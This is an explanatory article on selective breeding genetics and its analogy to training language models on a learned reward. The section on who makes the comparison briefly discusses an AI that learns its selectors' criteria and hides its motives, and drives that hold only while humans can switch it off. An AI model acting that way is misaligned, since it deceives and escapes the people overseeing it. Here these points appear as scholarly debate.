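# Selective breeding, the loss of genetic variation, and optimizing AI against a learned reward

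## What are breeders doing, and why compare it with training an AI?

Selective breeding means choosing which animals or plants reproduce, so that later generations show more of a trait that people want. Farmers did it by eye for thousands of years. Over the past century, geneticists have developed a mathematical theory that predicts how much a trait will change in one generation, and breeders have recorded what happens when they select for a single trait for decades. Some of those records show that a population under strong selection can lose much of the inherited variation that selection depends on, that its members can become closely related, and that further gains in growth or milk yield can come at the expense of health and fertility.

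Companies that develop AI do something similar. They train a language model to produce outputs that score well on some measure of quality, which is only a proxy for what they want. Several writers have therefore proposed breeding as a model of what heavy training does to an AI, some to reassure their readers and others to alarm them.

### One generation of breeding

A breeder who wants heavier chickens weighs every bird at six weeks, mates the heaviest ones, and weighs their chicks at the same age. Suppose the flock's weights follow a bell curve with an average of 2,000 grams and a standard deviation of 200 grams. If the breeder mates the heaviest fifth, those parents average about 2,280 grams.

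When breeders select the heaviest chickens as parents, the chicks will on average weigh less than their parents did. Some of the parents were heavy because they had a warm corner of the shed or a better place at the feeder, and their chicks don't inherit these advantages. Geneticists therefore split the variance in a trait (the square of its standard deviation) into the genetic variance, which comes from differences in genes, and a part that comes from everything else. Each parent passes on only one of its two copies of every gene, which breaks up effects that depend on a particular combination of copies. Parents predictably transmit only the sum of the average effects of single gene versions. The variance due to those effects is the additive genetic variance, V_A, and its share of the total variance, V_P, is the heritability, h² = V_A / V_P.

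The breeder's equation joins these quantities:

R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is the difference in average weight between the chosen parents and the flock they came from. The response, R, is the difference in average weight between their offspring and that flock. With a heritability of 0.3 and parents that average 280 grams heavier than their flock, the response is 0.3 × 280 = 84 grams, so the new flock averages 2,084 grams.

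Heritability is the multiplier because it is the slope of the line relating offspring to parents. The covariance between a chick's weight and its parents' average weight is half of V_A. The variance of that average is half of V_P, provided the parents are unrelated and pair up without regard to each other's weight. The slope is the covariance divided by the variance, which is V_A / V_P. The prediction also assumes that the relation is linear and that both generations grow up in similar conditions.

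Breeders often divide S by the trait's standard deviation, σ, so that they can compare selection across traits. The result is the selection intensity, i, which in the example is 280 / 200 = 1.4. The response is then R = i h² σ. Intensity rises slowly as the breeder keeps a smaller share of the birds. Keeping the heaviest 1% instead of the heaviest 20% raises i from 1.4 to about 2.67 and the response from 84 grams to 160. The gain not quite doubles, and the next generation descends from only a twentieth as many parents.

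Heritability describes a population in a given environment, so a value of 0.3 does not mean that genes supply 30% of any one bird's weight. If the farmer feeds the birds more evenly, heritability rises even though no genes have changed. If every bird carries the same versions of the genes for weight, heritability is zero and selection has no effect, no matter how strongly genes influence weight.

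People also use the word "fitness" in two ways. Population geneticists use it to mean the average number of descendants that each copy of a gene version leaves. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, an online essay about evolution and AI, gives an invented example in which a hobbyist with 100 moths wants paler ones. A single gene has a light version, which makes up 60% of the copies, and a dark one. The hobbyist breeds from all 36 moths that carry two light copies, 36 of the 48 that carry one of each, and 8 of the 16 that carry two dark copies. If every chosen moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, the 120 original light copies leave 5,400 descendants and the 80 dark copies leave 2,600. The light version therefore has a fitness of 45 and the dark version 32.5, and the share of light copies rises to 67.5%. Fitness in this sense measures how strongly the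 hobbyist's selection favours each version.

Livestock breeders usually use "fitness" to mean an organism's own capacity to survive and reproduce, not counting the breeder's choice of parents. A hen that grows fast but hatches few chicks has low fitness in this sense, even if the breeder keeps her for breeding. This is the sense in which selection can damage fitness.

### Training on a learned reward

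A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or fragment of a word. It writes an answer by drawing one fragment after another, so it implicitly assigns a probability to every answer it could give to a question. This distribution over outputs is called the model's policy. Developers first train the network to predict large quantities of text. They then train it on a reward, which changes the policy it learned in the first stage.

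The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Demystifying AI Agents* (2025) summarises. People rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and developers then fit a second network, the reward model, to these rankings. In the standard version, the reward model gives each answer a number r, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). This probability is 73% if A scores one point higher than B, and 88% if it scores two points higher. Developers adjust the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It can then score answers no person has read, and these scores are the learned reward.

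The rest of the training repeats in a loop. The language model writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. A training algorithm then calculates a small change to each of the language model's weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. It applies these changes, and the next round starts with the updated model.

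Developers can also take the judgments from an AI that follows a set of written principles. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as noisy but low in bias, and AI feedback as less noisy but more biased. Chicken breeders can face both problems when they weigh their birds. Random errors in the scale lower heritability and slow progress. If the scale is steady but counts retained water as meat, the breeder can make rapid progress, but towards birds that hold more water.

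Entropy is one of two quantities that describe what training does to a policy. It measures, in bits, how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible outputs. Its formula is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the outputs. A model that gives four answers a 25% chance each has an entropy of 2 bits. If training raises one answer to 97% and lowers the others to 1% each, entropy falls to about 0.24 bits.

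Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained policy p has moved from the starting policy q. It is Σ p log₂(p/q), which is zero when the two are identical and about 1.76 bits in this example. Developers commonly subtract a multiple of it from the reward to discourage the policy from moving far from q, and researchers use it to measure how much optimization has taken place.

A policy can change a lot without losing variety. If it starts with 97% on one answer and ends with 97% on another, its entropy can stay the same while the KL divergence between the two policies exceeds 6 bits. Anyone arguing from breeding to AI therefore has to make clear whether they mean loss of variety or distance from the starting policy.

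A developer can also optimize against a reward without changing any weights. In best-of-n, the developer draws n outputs from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. This is like a breeder choosing parents but not mating them. It helps only if the outputs differ, because sixteen identical answers are no better than one.

Breeders and AI developers both have a true goal, such as a profitable flock or a helpful assistant, and act on a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as weight at six weeks or the reward model's score. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this happens. The mildest results from noise alone. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, selecting for a high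 proxy also selects for lucky errors, so the goal improves by less than the proxy suggests. The chicken breeder sees this every generation, when 196 of the parents' 280 extra grams do not reappear in the chicks. Noise shrinks the gain but does not turn it into a loss. A worse case arises when selection leads to extreme values, where the earlier relation between proxy and goal no longer holds.

### Who makes the comparison

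Much of the appeal of the breeding analogy comes from a dispute about natural selection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, has argued that evolution optimized humans for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, success in spreading one's genes through offspring and relatives), yet humans took up contraception once they had the technology. If so, training an AI towards a goal gives little assurance that it will still pursue that goal when its circumstances change. The moth example is part of a reply to this argument. The hobbyist selects for paleness, and the fitness figures only measure how strong that selection is. In natural selection, the favored traits also keep changing. Soot made dark moths common in English cities, and cleaner air brought the light ones back. On this view, a developer who keeps the selection criterion fixed should be more likely to get what the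 training selected for.

Those who prefer the breeding analogy add that developers choose the texts and tasks a model meets, much as breeders choose the conditions in which animals live, and they find the example of dogs encouraging. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make the fullest case in *The Selfish Machine?*, which answers the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who had argued that competition would make AI systems selfish in the way that natural selection makes animals selfish. They reply that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. People bred many dogs for meekness and obedience, and killed aggressive animals or kept them from breeding. So far, humans have similar control over AI systems, because they decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. Boudry and Friederich do not conclude that such systems are safe, since breeders have also produced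 fighting dogs, and an army could select AI for lethality. They also grant that a sufficiently aware AI might work out the criteria by which humans select it and hide its motives, though they answer that such a plan already presupposes a selfish AI. The analogy is weakest on this point, because dogs cannot learn the criteria breeders use.

Some advocates hold that training improves on breeding because a breeder has to wait for useful variants to appear, while the training algorithm calculates which way to change each weight to increase the reward. This may well make training better at instilling what the reward measures, but it doesn't correct a reward that measures the wrong thing.

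Some people still think natural selection is the closer analogy. A commenter on *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* accepts the moth calculation but denies that the two cases are alike. The hobbyist chooses a colour and then decides which moths survive, whereas in nature the conditions for survival determine which colour is favoured. Human drives led to children in the ancestral environment, but the same drives have different results in the modern one. An AI could likewise have a drive that produced good behaviour only while humans were able to switch the AI off. Others add that an AI might one day have far wider powers than it had in training, and that no test could reproduce this change convincingly. This is a serious objection to taking reassurance from dog breeding. However, it concerns what an AI would do outside training, and leaves open whether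 breeding is a good guide to what happens to a policy during optimization.

In a 2026 PNAS paper, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them (abstract reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*). They see danger in breeder scenarios too. Animal breeders selected traits that left human control intact, while developers select AI for cognitive capacity, which may erode control (figure caption republished in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*).

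In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that chess computers have grown far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But in their joint paper, he and Friederich had described a chess program as having no conception of what it is or how it was trained, so the example reveals little about a system that does have one. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add that evaluation of complex AI will inevitably be "phenotypic". Testers see outward behaviour, as a breeder sees the animal and not its genes, and can miss rare catastrophic failures.

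Two arguments use chickens as a warning. In one, modern meat birds, and featherless or blind strains that would suit hot or crowded sheds, foreshadow a future in which competition removes whatever is unprofitable, including conscious experience. The other, called the "Darwinian honeymoon", is that domestication at first brought chickens food, shelter and enormous numbers, and their welfare collapsed only when antibiotics, mechanised processing and faster-growing breeds made it profitable to disregard it. Humans, on this argument, may be enjoying a similar early phase of economic growth.

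These stories assign the roles differently from the one about dogs. In the honeymoon argument, humanity is the chicken and the economy is the breeder, so the lesson concerns a conflict of interests between the optimizer and the optimized. A developer who trains a model on a learned reward is instead in the poultry company's position, and the relevant question is whether breeders have damaged their own goals. They sometimes have, since a broiler's heart or leg failure before slaughter harms the company as well as the bird.

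### Three claims to test

Most of these arguments concern temperament, and few contain any numbers. Breeders themselves report different problems, which geneticists have measured for decades. If breeding is a good model of optimization against a learned reward, three claims about breeding should also hold for that kind of optimization.

Strong selection reduces the additive genetic variance (V_A) that the response to selection (R) depends on. Part of the loss, the Bulmer effect, appears within a few generations because selected parents resemble one another. More variance is lost as favoured gene versions spread until they have replaced the alternatives, a state called fixation. Once V_A is gone, R is zero however strongly the breeder selects. By analogy, training an AI should lower its policy's entropy, and further gains should then shrink because its outputs differ less.

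**Strong selection leads to inbreeding depression.** When few animals become parents, their descendants soon have only relatives to mate with. Offspring then more often inherit the same harmful gene version from both parents, and health, fertility and yield decline. A language model doesn't mate or have paired copies of genes, so it is harder to say whether inbreeding depression has a counterpart in AI training, or what it would be.

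**Strong selection breaks the link between the selected trait and fitness.** Faster growth or higher yield may accompany good health at first and later harm it. The corresponding prediction for AI is overoptimization, in which the proxy score keeps rising while performance on the true goal falls.

Each of these claims can be true or false independently of the others. A herd may keep ample genetic variation for milk yield while its fertility declines, and a model may keep giving varied answers while those answers score higher on the reward model but satisfy users less.

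## How does selection reduce the genetic variation it depends on?

The breeder's equation predicts the result of one generation of selection. To predict the result of the tenth, a breeder also has to know how much additive genetic variance remains. The Bulmer effect and fixation both reduce it, and when few animals breed, some gene versions also die out by chance, including good ones. The Bulmer effect is quick but temporary, while the other two losses are slower and only mutation or outside breeding stock can reverse them.

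### The Bulmer effect

Suppose the chicken farmer again breeds from the heaviest fifth of the flock, but that the heritability of weight is now 0.4. The standard deviation is still 200 grams, so the total variance is 40,000 square grams and the additive genetic variance is 16,000. The parents all weigh more than some cut-off, so their weights vary much less than the flock's. For a bell curve, selection removes this fraction of the variance in weight:

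k = i(i − x)

Here i is the selection intensity and x is the cut-off, in standard deviations above the mean. The heaviest fifth of the flock starts 0.84 standard deviations above the mean and averages 1.40 above it, so k = 1.40 × (1.40 − 0.84) ≈ 0.78. The variance in weight among the parents is therefore about 22% of the flock's.

Their genes vary more than that, because weight is a rough guide to genes. When the farmer selects on each bird's own weight, the genetic variance among the parents falls by the fraction h²k, which here is 0.4 × 0.78, or 31%. Du, Bernstein and colleagues (2021), in *Short-term effects of controlled mating and selection on the genetic variance*, set out what happens in the next generation. A chick's genetic merit is half its father's plus half its mother's, plus a random deviation that depends on which of its two copies of each gene each parent happened to pass on.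 Halving a quantity divides its variance by four, so the two parents together transmit half of the variance that exists among parents. The random deviation contributes a further half of the original variance, V0, and the choice of parents does not affect it. This gives

V′ = ½V(1 − h²k) + ½V0

where V is the genetic variance in one generation and V′ the variance in the next. In the first generation V equals V0, and V′ is 0.84 of V0, a fall of about 16%. Heritability then falls too, because the environmental part of the variance hasn't changed, and the farmer has to recalculate h² before applying the formula again.

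| Generation | Genetic variance (% of original) | Heritability | Response (grams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.40 | 112 |
| 2 | 84 | 0.36 | 98 |
| 3 | 80 | 0.35 | 94 |
| 4 | 79 | 0.35 | 93 |
| Eventually | 79 | 0.34 | 92 |

The genetic variance settles about 21% below its starting value. The response to selection falls from 0.89 to 0.73 of the original genetic standard deviation (126 grams) and then stays there.

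Selection can reduce genetic variation without eliminating any gene version. Misztal, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging issues in genomic selection*, explain this with two genes, each with a good version (A or B) and a poor one (a or b). The combinations AB, Ab, aB and ab start out equally common. If selection makes AB 20% more successful than average and ab 20% less, AB rises to 30% of the population, ab falls to 20%, and the two mixed combinations stay at 25% each. A and B now each have a frequency of 55%. If they were independent, they would occur together in 30.25% of cases, but they do so in only 30%. Good versions therefore occur with poor ones slightly more often than chance would predict, and their effects partly cancel. One pair has little effect, but a trait that depends on a thousand genes has about half a million pairs.

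Reproduction breaks up these associations. According to *Linkage disequilibrium and genetic variability* (Bulmer, 1974), half of the accumulated shortfall in variance survives into the next generation if genes pass to offspring independently of one another. Under steady selection, new associations form as old ones decay, and the variance levels off when the two processes balance. These associations alone can never reduce the variance below half of V0, however strong the selection, because the random draw of gene copies always supplies that half.

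Once selection stops, no new associations form to replace those that decay. The farmer's shortfall of 21% would shrink to about 11% after one generation of random mating and 5% after two. In *Impact of Selection on Genetic Variance*, Dekkers works through a harsher case, with a heritability of 0.5 and only the best 5% of animals selected. The genetic variance drops from 100 to 78 in one generation and to 73 by the fourth. When selection stops after five generations, the variance climbs back to 87, 93 and then 97 over the next three generations. The breeder keeps all of the gain in the animals' average merit while the variance recovers.

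Genes that lie close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, which slows the recovery of genetic variance and increases the loss. Bulmer calculated that for a trait with a heritability of 0.5 and a k of 0.75, genetic variance would fall by about 24% if all the genes recombined freely. It would fall by about 54% with the tighter linkage plausible in fruit flies, which have few chromosomes and no exchange between paired chromosomes in males.

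The Bulmer effect also grows with the accuracy of selection. Van Grevenhof, Van Arendonk and Bijma calculated in *Response to genomic selection* (2012) that selecting the best 5% of animals on their own records would eventually reduce the response to selection from its first-generation level by 7% when heritability was 0.1, and by 21% when it was 0.5. When breeders measure merit poorly, the parents they choose are still fairly varied genetically.

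### Fixation of favourable genes

Selection also changes how common each gene version is. A gene with two versions, at frequencies p and q, contributes 2pqα² to the additive genetic variance, where α is the average effect of replacing a copy of one version with a copy of the other. The sum of these contributions over all genes is the genic variance. *Practical Considerations When Using Mendelian Sampling Variances for Selection Decisions* reports the genic variance separately from the variance of the animals' actual merit, because the genic variance leaves out the associations that cause the Bulmer effect.

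If α is 10 grams, a gene contributes 50 square grams when both versions are equally common, 18 when the better one has reached 90%, and nothing once it is fixed. If the better version starts out rare, at 5%, the gene contributes only 9.5 square grams, so its contribution rises about fivefold before it starts to fall. Hill (2010) argues in a review of the field, *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, that such increases may largely make up for the variation lost at genes whose better version was already common.

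The speed of fixation depends on how many genes share the work. The geneticist Alan Robertson worked out the theory in 1960, and from it the rise in a favourable version's frequency over one generation is about

Δp = iαpq / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the trait. Suppose that just ten genes, each with its two versions equally common, account for all of the farmer's 16,000 square grams. Each α is then 57 grams, and every favourable version jumps from 50% to 60% in a single generation. Fixing all ten would add 566 grams, only about five times the first response. If a thousand genes produce the same variance, α is 5.7 grams and the frequencies move from 50% to 51%. The flock still gains 112 grams in the first generation, but the total available is now about 5,660 grams.

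The farmer could not tell these two flocks apart at the start, because they have the same variance, heritability and first response to selection. Robertson (1960) pointed out in *A theory of limits in artificial selection* that a breeder can't tell from the initial genetic variance how far selection can eventually go.

### Loss by chance

Even without selection, a small population loses variation. If the effective population size, Ne, is 50, each new generation draws the equivalent of 100 copies of every gene from the previous generation. Two copies in the new generation have a 1 in 100 chance of descending from the same copy in the previous one, and if they do, they are identical unless one has mutated. Genetic variance therefore falls by an average of 1/(2Ne), or 1%, per generation. About 90% of it remains after 10 generations, 61% after 50 and 37% after 100.

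This is far slower than the 16% that the Bulmer effect took in one generation, but random mating will not bring the variance back.

Ne is often smaller than the number of parents. If N parents leave an average of two breeding offspring each, and this number varies among parents with variance V_n, then Ne = 4N/(2 + V_n). A variance of 2, which is expected from chance alone, makes Ne equal to N, while a variance of 6 halves it. Selection increases this variance. *Impact of selection on effective population size* recounts Robertson's 1961 observation that the relatives of a selected animal are more likely to be selected themselves, since relatives resemble one another. A breeder who selects hard therefore tends to draw the parents from a few good families, which also speeds up the loss of variation by chance.

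Chance can also eliminate the versions the breeder wants. If a favourable version starts at frequency q, and animals with two copies of it have a selective advantage s over animals with none, its probability of eventual fixation is

u = (1 − e^(−2Ne·s·q)) / (1 − e^(−2Ne·s))

In the chicken flock, a gene has an s of 0.04 if two good copies together add 5.7 grams. If the good version starts at 10%, it has a 34% chance of fixation when Ne is 50, so the flock will probably lose it. When Ne is 250, the chance is 86%. A brief bottleneck is especially likely to eliminate rare versions. In Robertson's example, a population is reduced to a single breeding pair for one generation. A version with a frequency of 5% has only an 18.5% chance of being among the pair's four copies of the gene, and if it is not, later selection cannot recover it.

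### Robertson's limit

Robertson combined selection and chance loss to ask how far a closed population can go. If each gene's effect is very small, chance largely determines when the gene becomes fixed, and selection only tilts the odds. Genetic variance then falls by the fraction 1/(2Ne) each generation, and the response (R) falls with it. If the first response is R₁, the total is

R₁ × [1 + (1 − 1/(2Ne)) + (1 − 1/(2Ne))² + …] = 2Ne × R₁

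With an Ne of 50, the total response is 100 times the response in the first generation, and the population gets halfway there in about 1.4Ne generations, or 70. For the farmer's flock, this would mean a gain of 11 kilograms at six weeks of age, which is not a realistic prediction. Robertson himself thought the theory was mainly useful for designing and interpreting experiments.

The formula assumes that gene effects add up, that genes are inherited independently, that no new mutations arise, and that natural selection does not oppose the breeder. It also assumes that each gene's effect stays constant relative to the trait's standard deviation. The figure of 2Ne, often quoted as a maximum, is one only under these conditions and when each gene's effect is small. The total response can approach 4Ne times the first response when favourable versions of genes start out rare and are under strong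 selection. It can be higher still for a recessive version, which affects the trait only in animals with two copies, reaching about 7Ne times the first response if the version starts at a frequency of 10%. In the ten-gene flock, by contrast, the total could never exceed about five times the first response, however many birds the farmer kept.

Robertson's theory also implies that strict selection can reduce the long-run response. If the farmer can weigh only a fixed number of birds, keeping fewer of them raises i but lowers Ne. As long as gene effects are small, the long-run total depends on the product of i and Ne, which is largest when the farmer keeps half the birds. Compared with keeping half, keeping the heaviest fifth raises the first response by about three-quarters but lowers the long-run total by 30%, and keeping only the heaviest 1% lowers the total by 93%. The loss is much smaller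 in a very large flock, where nearly all the useful versions of genes reach fixation anyway.

Experiments broadly support Robertson's theory. CSHL Press' *The Total Response to Selection on a Quantitative Trait*, a supplement to a textbook on evolution, plots the results of a range of selection experiments, giving the response after 50 generations as a multiple of the response in the first. For an effective population size (Ne) of 50, the theory predicts a multiple of about 40. The results lie just below the predicted curve, which the supplement attributes to variance being lost through selection as well as through chance.

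Very small populations can keep responding to selection for some time. In the Longshanks experiment, researchers bred mice for longer shin bones from only 14 to 16 pairs per generation. *An integrative genomic analysis of the Longshanks selection experiment* estimates Ne at 46, which by Robertson's reasoning would place the limit at roughly 90 generations. The mice were still responding steadily at generation 17. Other lines from similar mice, selected for running or nest-building, stopped responding at around generation 20 to 25. The researchers suspect that natural selection was opposing the breeders' selection in those lines. If so, the lines may still have had genetic variance when they stopped responding.

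### Very many genes, and new mutations

If a million genes shared the flock's genetic variance equally, the first generation of selection would move each frequency by only about 0.03 percentage points. The farmer would still gain 112 grams, and the genic variance would hardly change. Geneticists take this to its limit in the infinitesimal model, in which infinitely many genes each have an infinitely small effect. *The infinitesimal model with dominance* (2022) defines the model by how offspring vary within a family. Their genetic values follow a bell curve around the average of their parents, and the curve is as wide for two outstanding parents as for two mediocre ones, provided that inbreeding and the relatedness between mates are the same in both pairs.

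Under this model, selection causes the Bulmer effect but removes no gene versions. Permanent loss of variation comes only from inbreeding, at the rate 1/(2Ne). Barton (2022) explains in *The “New Synthesis”* that this is why Robertson's limit follows from the model. In an infinitely large population, selection would produce the same gain every generation forever.

Even that conclusion depends on genes being inherited independently. In *Singular effect of linkage on long-term genetic gain in Fisher's infinitesimal model*, Tourrette and Martin (2024) modelled infinitely many genes on a single chromosome, where neighbouring genes tend to be inherited together. They found that the variance and the gain per generation both shrink towards zero, but so slowly that the accumulated gain has no upper bound.

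The model assumes infinitely many genes, which no organism has. Hill calls it biologically unrealistic but adds that predictions based on it have worked well in practice. Data on human height suggest a reason. By 2010, geneticists had found almost 50 gene variants that affect height, probably among the most important ones, yet together they accounted for only about 5% of the genetic variation. The rest presumably comes from a great many variants with smaller effects. This reasoning doesn't apply to traits that depend on a few genes of large effect, such as pigmentation or pesticide resistance.

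Mutation adds new variance, which Hill puts at about 0.1% of the environmental variance per generation for a typical trait. In the chicken flock, that is 24 square grams a year with one generation a year, while chance removes 160 square grams at an Ne of 50. Mutation would therefore replace about 15% of the loss at first. As the variance shrinks, chance removes less of it, until the loss equals the gain when the variance is 2Ne times what mutation adds each generation. If mutations had no effect on survival or fertility, this would sustain a heritability of about 0.09 with an Ne of 50 and one-third with an Ne of 250. These figures are optimistic because many mutations are harmful. Over a few dozen generations, a breeder depends mostly on the variation that was there at the start.

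### What breeders have lost in practice

Macedo, Christensen and Legarra (2020), in *Selection and drift reduce genetic variation for milk yield*, estimated how much selection had reduced genetic variance in French Manech Tête Rousse sheep. They used a pedigree of some 541,000 animals and 1.8 million milk records from 1978 to 2017, which span about ten sheep generations. From the pedigree, they calculated how much variance would have remained if only the sheep's growing relatedness had reduced it. They then estimated the variance from the milk records and attributed the difference to selection.

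Among females, genetic variance for milk yield had fallen by about 13%. Chance loss accounted for 3 percentage points and the Bulmer effect for the other 10. Those 10 points also include any variance lost as favourable gene versions spread, because the method does not separate changes in gene frequency from the Bulmer effect. Macedo and colleagues expect that loss to be small over so few generations. Their theoretical calculations gave similar Bulmer losses of 15% for selection on milk yield alone and 8% for a broader goal that included milk composition and udder health.

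After 2011, the variance began to rise again. The breeders had selected for milk yield alone until 2003, then for fat and protein, and had also put some selection pressure on resistance to scrapie, a fatal brain disease. Theory predicts a recovery after such a change, because associations built up by selection for one goal decay when the goal changes. But Macedo and colleagues could not tell whether the earlier levelling-off came from the changed goals or from the balance that the Bulmer effect reaches by itself. They conclude that breeders can avoid serious loss of variation with mild control of Ne and occasional changes of goal.

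Broiler chickens, which breeders select much more intensively, show even less sign of depletion. *Genetic Variance Estimation over Time in Broiler Breeding Programmes* reports a slight increase in estimated genetic variance, where theory predicts a fall. Inbreeding was rising by only 0.6% per generation, so little variation should have been lost by chance, but that doesn't explain an increase.

Losses can be much larger over a longer period. In computer simulations of 50 generations, *The long-term effects of genomic selection* found that selection on the animals' own records left about 40% of the original genetic variance. Ten generations of sheep are too few to rule out such a decline. Much longer experiments provide better evidence, such as the one in which Illinois researchers have selected maize lines since 1896.

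## Did progress stop in the long breeding experiments?

In 1896, C. G. Hopkins of the University of Illinois began selecting maize for the chemical composition of its kernels, and his successors continued for more than a century. The experiment is the longest continuous genetics experiment in higher plants, according to *Maize selection passes the century mark* (2004). If strong selection generally exhausts the genetic variance it depends on, progress in these small, closed populations should have stopped long ago.

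### The Illinois maize experiment

Hopkins started from Burr's White, a variety whose plants pollinated one another freely, and founded four strains: high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein. According to *Predicted and Actual Responses During Long-Term Selection for Chemical Composition in Maize* (Leng, 1961), the researchers analysed 120 ears per strain each year (60 after the 28th generation) and took seed from the 20% with the most extreme oil or protein content. The selection intensity was therefore 1.4, as in the chicken flock. The researchers added no outside seed.

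| Strain | 1896 (%) | Generation 10 (%) | Generations 59–61 (%) | About generation 100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High oil | 4.70 | 7.37 | 14.83 | 22.4 |
| Low oil | 4.70 | 2.66 | 0.77 | about 0 |
| High protein | 10.92 | 14.26 | 22.84 | 26.9 |
| Low protein | 10.92 | 8.64 | 4.96 | about 5 |

The early figures come mainly from *Ten Generations of Corn Breeding* (Smith, 1908), and those for generations 59 to 61 come from Leng. In the last column, the figures for the high strains come from replicated trials reported in *From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007), and those for the low strains come from *Estimation, effectiveness and opportunities of long term genetic improvement in animals* (Hill, 2008).

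By 2005 the high-oil strain had been through 106 generations of selection and the high-protein strain through 105, and neither had reached a limit. The high-oil strain gained 0.22 percentage points per generation over the first nine generations and still gained 0.16 per generation between the 59th and the 100th. The two low strains made no progress after generation 76.

The low-oil and low-protein strains could not decline much further. Oil content cannot fall below zero, and *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* attributes the end of progress in the low-oil strain to the limits of measurement. Hill presumes that 5% protein is close to the minimum for a seed that can still germinate.

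In 1948, after 48 generations, the researchers tested whether the strains still had genetic variance. They kept selecting each strain in its original direction and started a new line from it that they selected in the opposite direction. Woodworth and Leng report in *Illinois chemical strains* that the high-protein seed averaged 21.20% protein for the continuing line and 16.63% for the reversed one. Soil or weather could cause a gap like that between ears, so the test depends on whether protein kept changing in the offspring.

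When researchers reversed the direction of selection in four lines, all four had changed significantly in the new direction after about 20 generations, although the low-oil line made little progress in the first two. The two reversed protein lines eventually passed each other. *Proteome balancing of the maize seed for higher nutritional value* puts the original high and low strains at 30% and 4% protein, the line reversed from high to low at 7%, and the line reversed from low to high at 15%. After seven generations of reversed selection, the researchers selected the high-oil line for higher oil again, and its oil content rose.

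Every strain therefore still had usable genetic variance at generation 48. The low strains kept falling for almost 30 more generations, so the reversal cannot show how much variance they had when they stopped. A breeding trial at generation 65, closer to when they stopped, found significant genetic variance in all four strains, though less in the low ones, and predicted further gains about as large as the past average. A physical floor explains the end of progress in the low strains better than a lack of genetic variance does.

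### How the high strains kept going

The strains were small enough to have lost most of their original variation by chance. Dudley reports inbreeding coefficients above 0.8 by generation 70, meaning a plant's two copies of a gene had more than an 80% chance of descending from the same ancestral copy. An effective population size (Ne) of about 22 would produce that figure. Robertson's limit of 2Ne times the first response would then be 44 × 0.22, or about 10 percentage points of oil, but the high-oil strain gained almost 18.

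Robertson's theory allows up to about twice the usual limit if the favourable gene versions start out rare. Dudley's estimates suggest that they did, with an average starting frequency of about 20% for versions that raise oil and 24% for those that raise protein. Researchers who crossed the high-oil and low-oil strains also found at least 50 gene regions that contributed to the difference between them, and *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* reports that none accounted for more than 2% of it.

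Heritability is a misleading guide to progress here. In the high-oil strain, the heritability implied by the actual response fell from 0.50 in the first nine generations to 0.08 in generations 59 to 88, yet progress per generation slowed by only about a quarter. By the breeder's equation, dividing each response by its heritability gives a selection differential of about 0.4 percentage points at first and 2 points later, so the ears must have varied much more in oil content by then. By the same rough arithmetic, the additive genetic variance was larger in the later period than at the start. Direct estimates of this variance in the high-oil and high-protein strains showed no significant change between generations 69 and 98.

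Geneticists disagree about where the later variance came from. Hill argues that the response increasingly depended on new mutations, because chance must have removed much of the original variation. Dudley gives more weight to epistasis, in which the effect of one gene depends on which versions of other genes are present. As selection changes those other genes, a gene that once had no effect on oil content can start to affect it. Crosses between the high-oil and low-oil strains had less oil than the average of their parents, which fits this explanation. But epistasis can only release existing variation, and Hill cites an experiment that began with a highly inbred line of mice, which had almost none. Researchers selected some of the mice for high body weight and others for low, and after 50 generations the two groups differed by about 20% of the average weight. Mutation must have supplied that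 difference, though epistasis may still have contributed in the maize.

### Why the forecasts failed

Researchers tried to predict the progress of the four Illinois strains three times, after 10, 28 and 50 generations. The first time, Edward East fitted curves to the results and concluded that all four strains would soon level off. Only the low-protein strain did, and its protein content began falling again after some 20 generations without progress. Leng counted 12 forecasts in all and found that only two or perhaps three came true.

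The researchers mistook a pause in the high-protein strain's progress for a limit. The strain had stopped improving by generation 38, and after generation 50 they expected no further gain, but over the next ten generations its protein content rose from 19.50% to 22.84%. Dudley and colleagues later suggested that part of the continued gain came from nitrogen fertilizer, which the researchers began adding in generation 53. The gain per generation rose from 0.14 to 0.26 percentage points, presumably because plants with genes for more protein now had the nitrogen to make it.

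Yearly fluctuations also obscured the trend. In Woodworth and Leng's figures, the high-protein strain averaged 17.60% in 1945 and 20.07% in 1946, a larger increase than a decade of selection usually produced.

Leng then used the breeder's equation to predict each decade's progress from the heritability and standard deviation of the decade before. Of 24 predictions, 14 were significantly too high, five were significantly too low and five were reasonably accurate. The heritability and the standard deviation both changed as selection went on.

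Leng made a more accurate forecast by splitting oil content into the size of the germ (the embryo, which holds most of the oil) and the percentage of oil in it. Leng projected each component forward from generation 40 and forecast 14.9% oil in the high strain at generation 60. The actual figure was 14.8%, while the breeder's equation had given 17.2%. Leng expected the strain to gain about one percentage point every ten generations after that, but over the next 40 generations it gained oil at almost twice that rate.

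### How to tell why a line has stopped

When a line stops responding to selection, geneticists can't tell why from its average alone. Suppose the chicken flock's average weight levels off at 3,000 grams. The farmer may have fixed every useful gene version, or the heaviest birds may hatch so few chicks that natural selection cancels what the farmer gains by choosing them. Geneticists can distinguish these explanations by stopping selection in part of the line and reversing it in another part.

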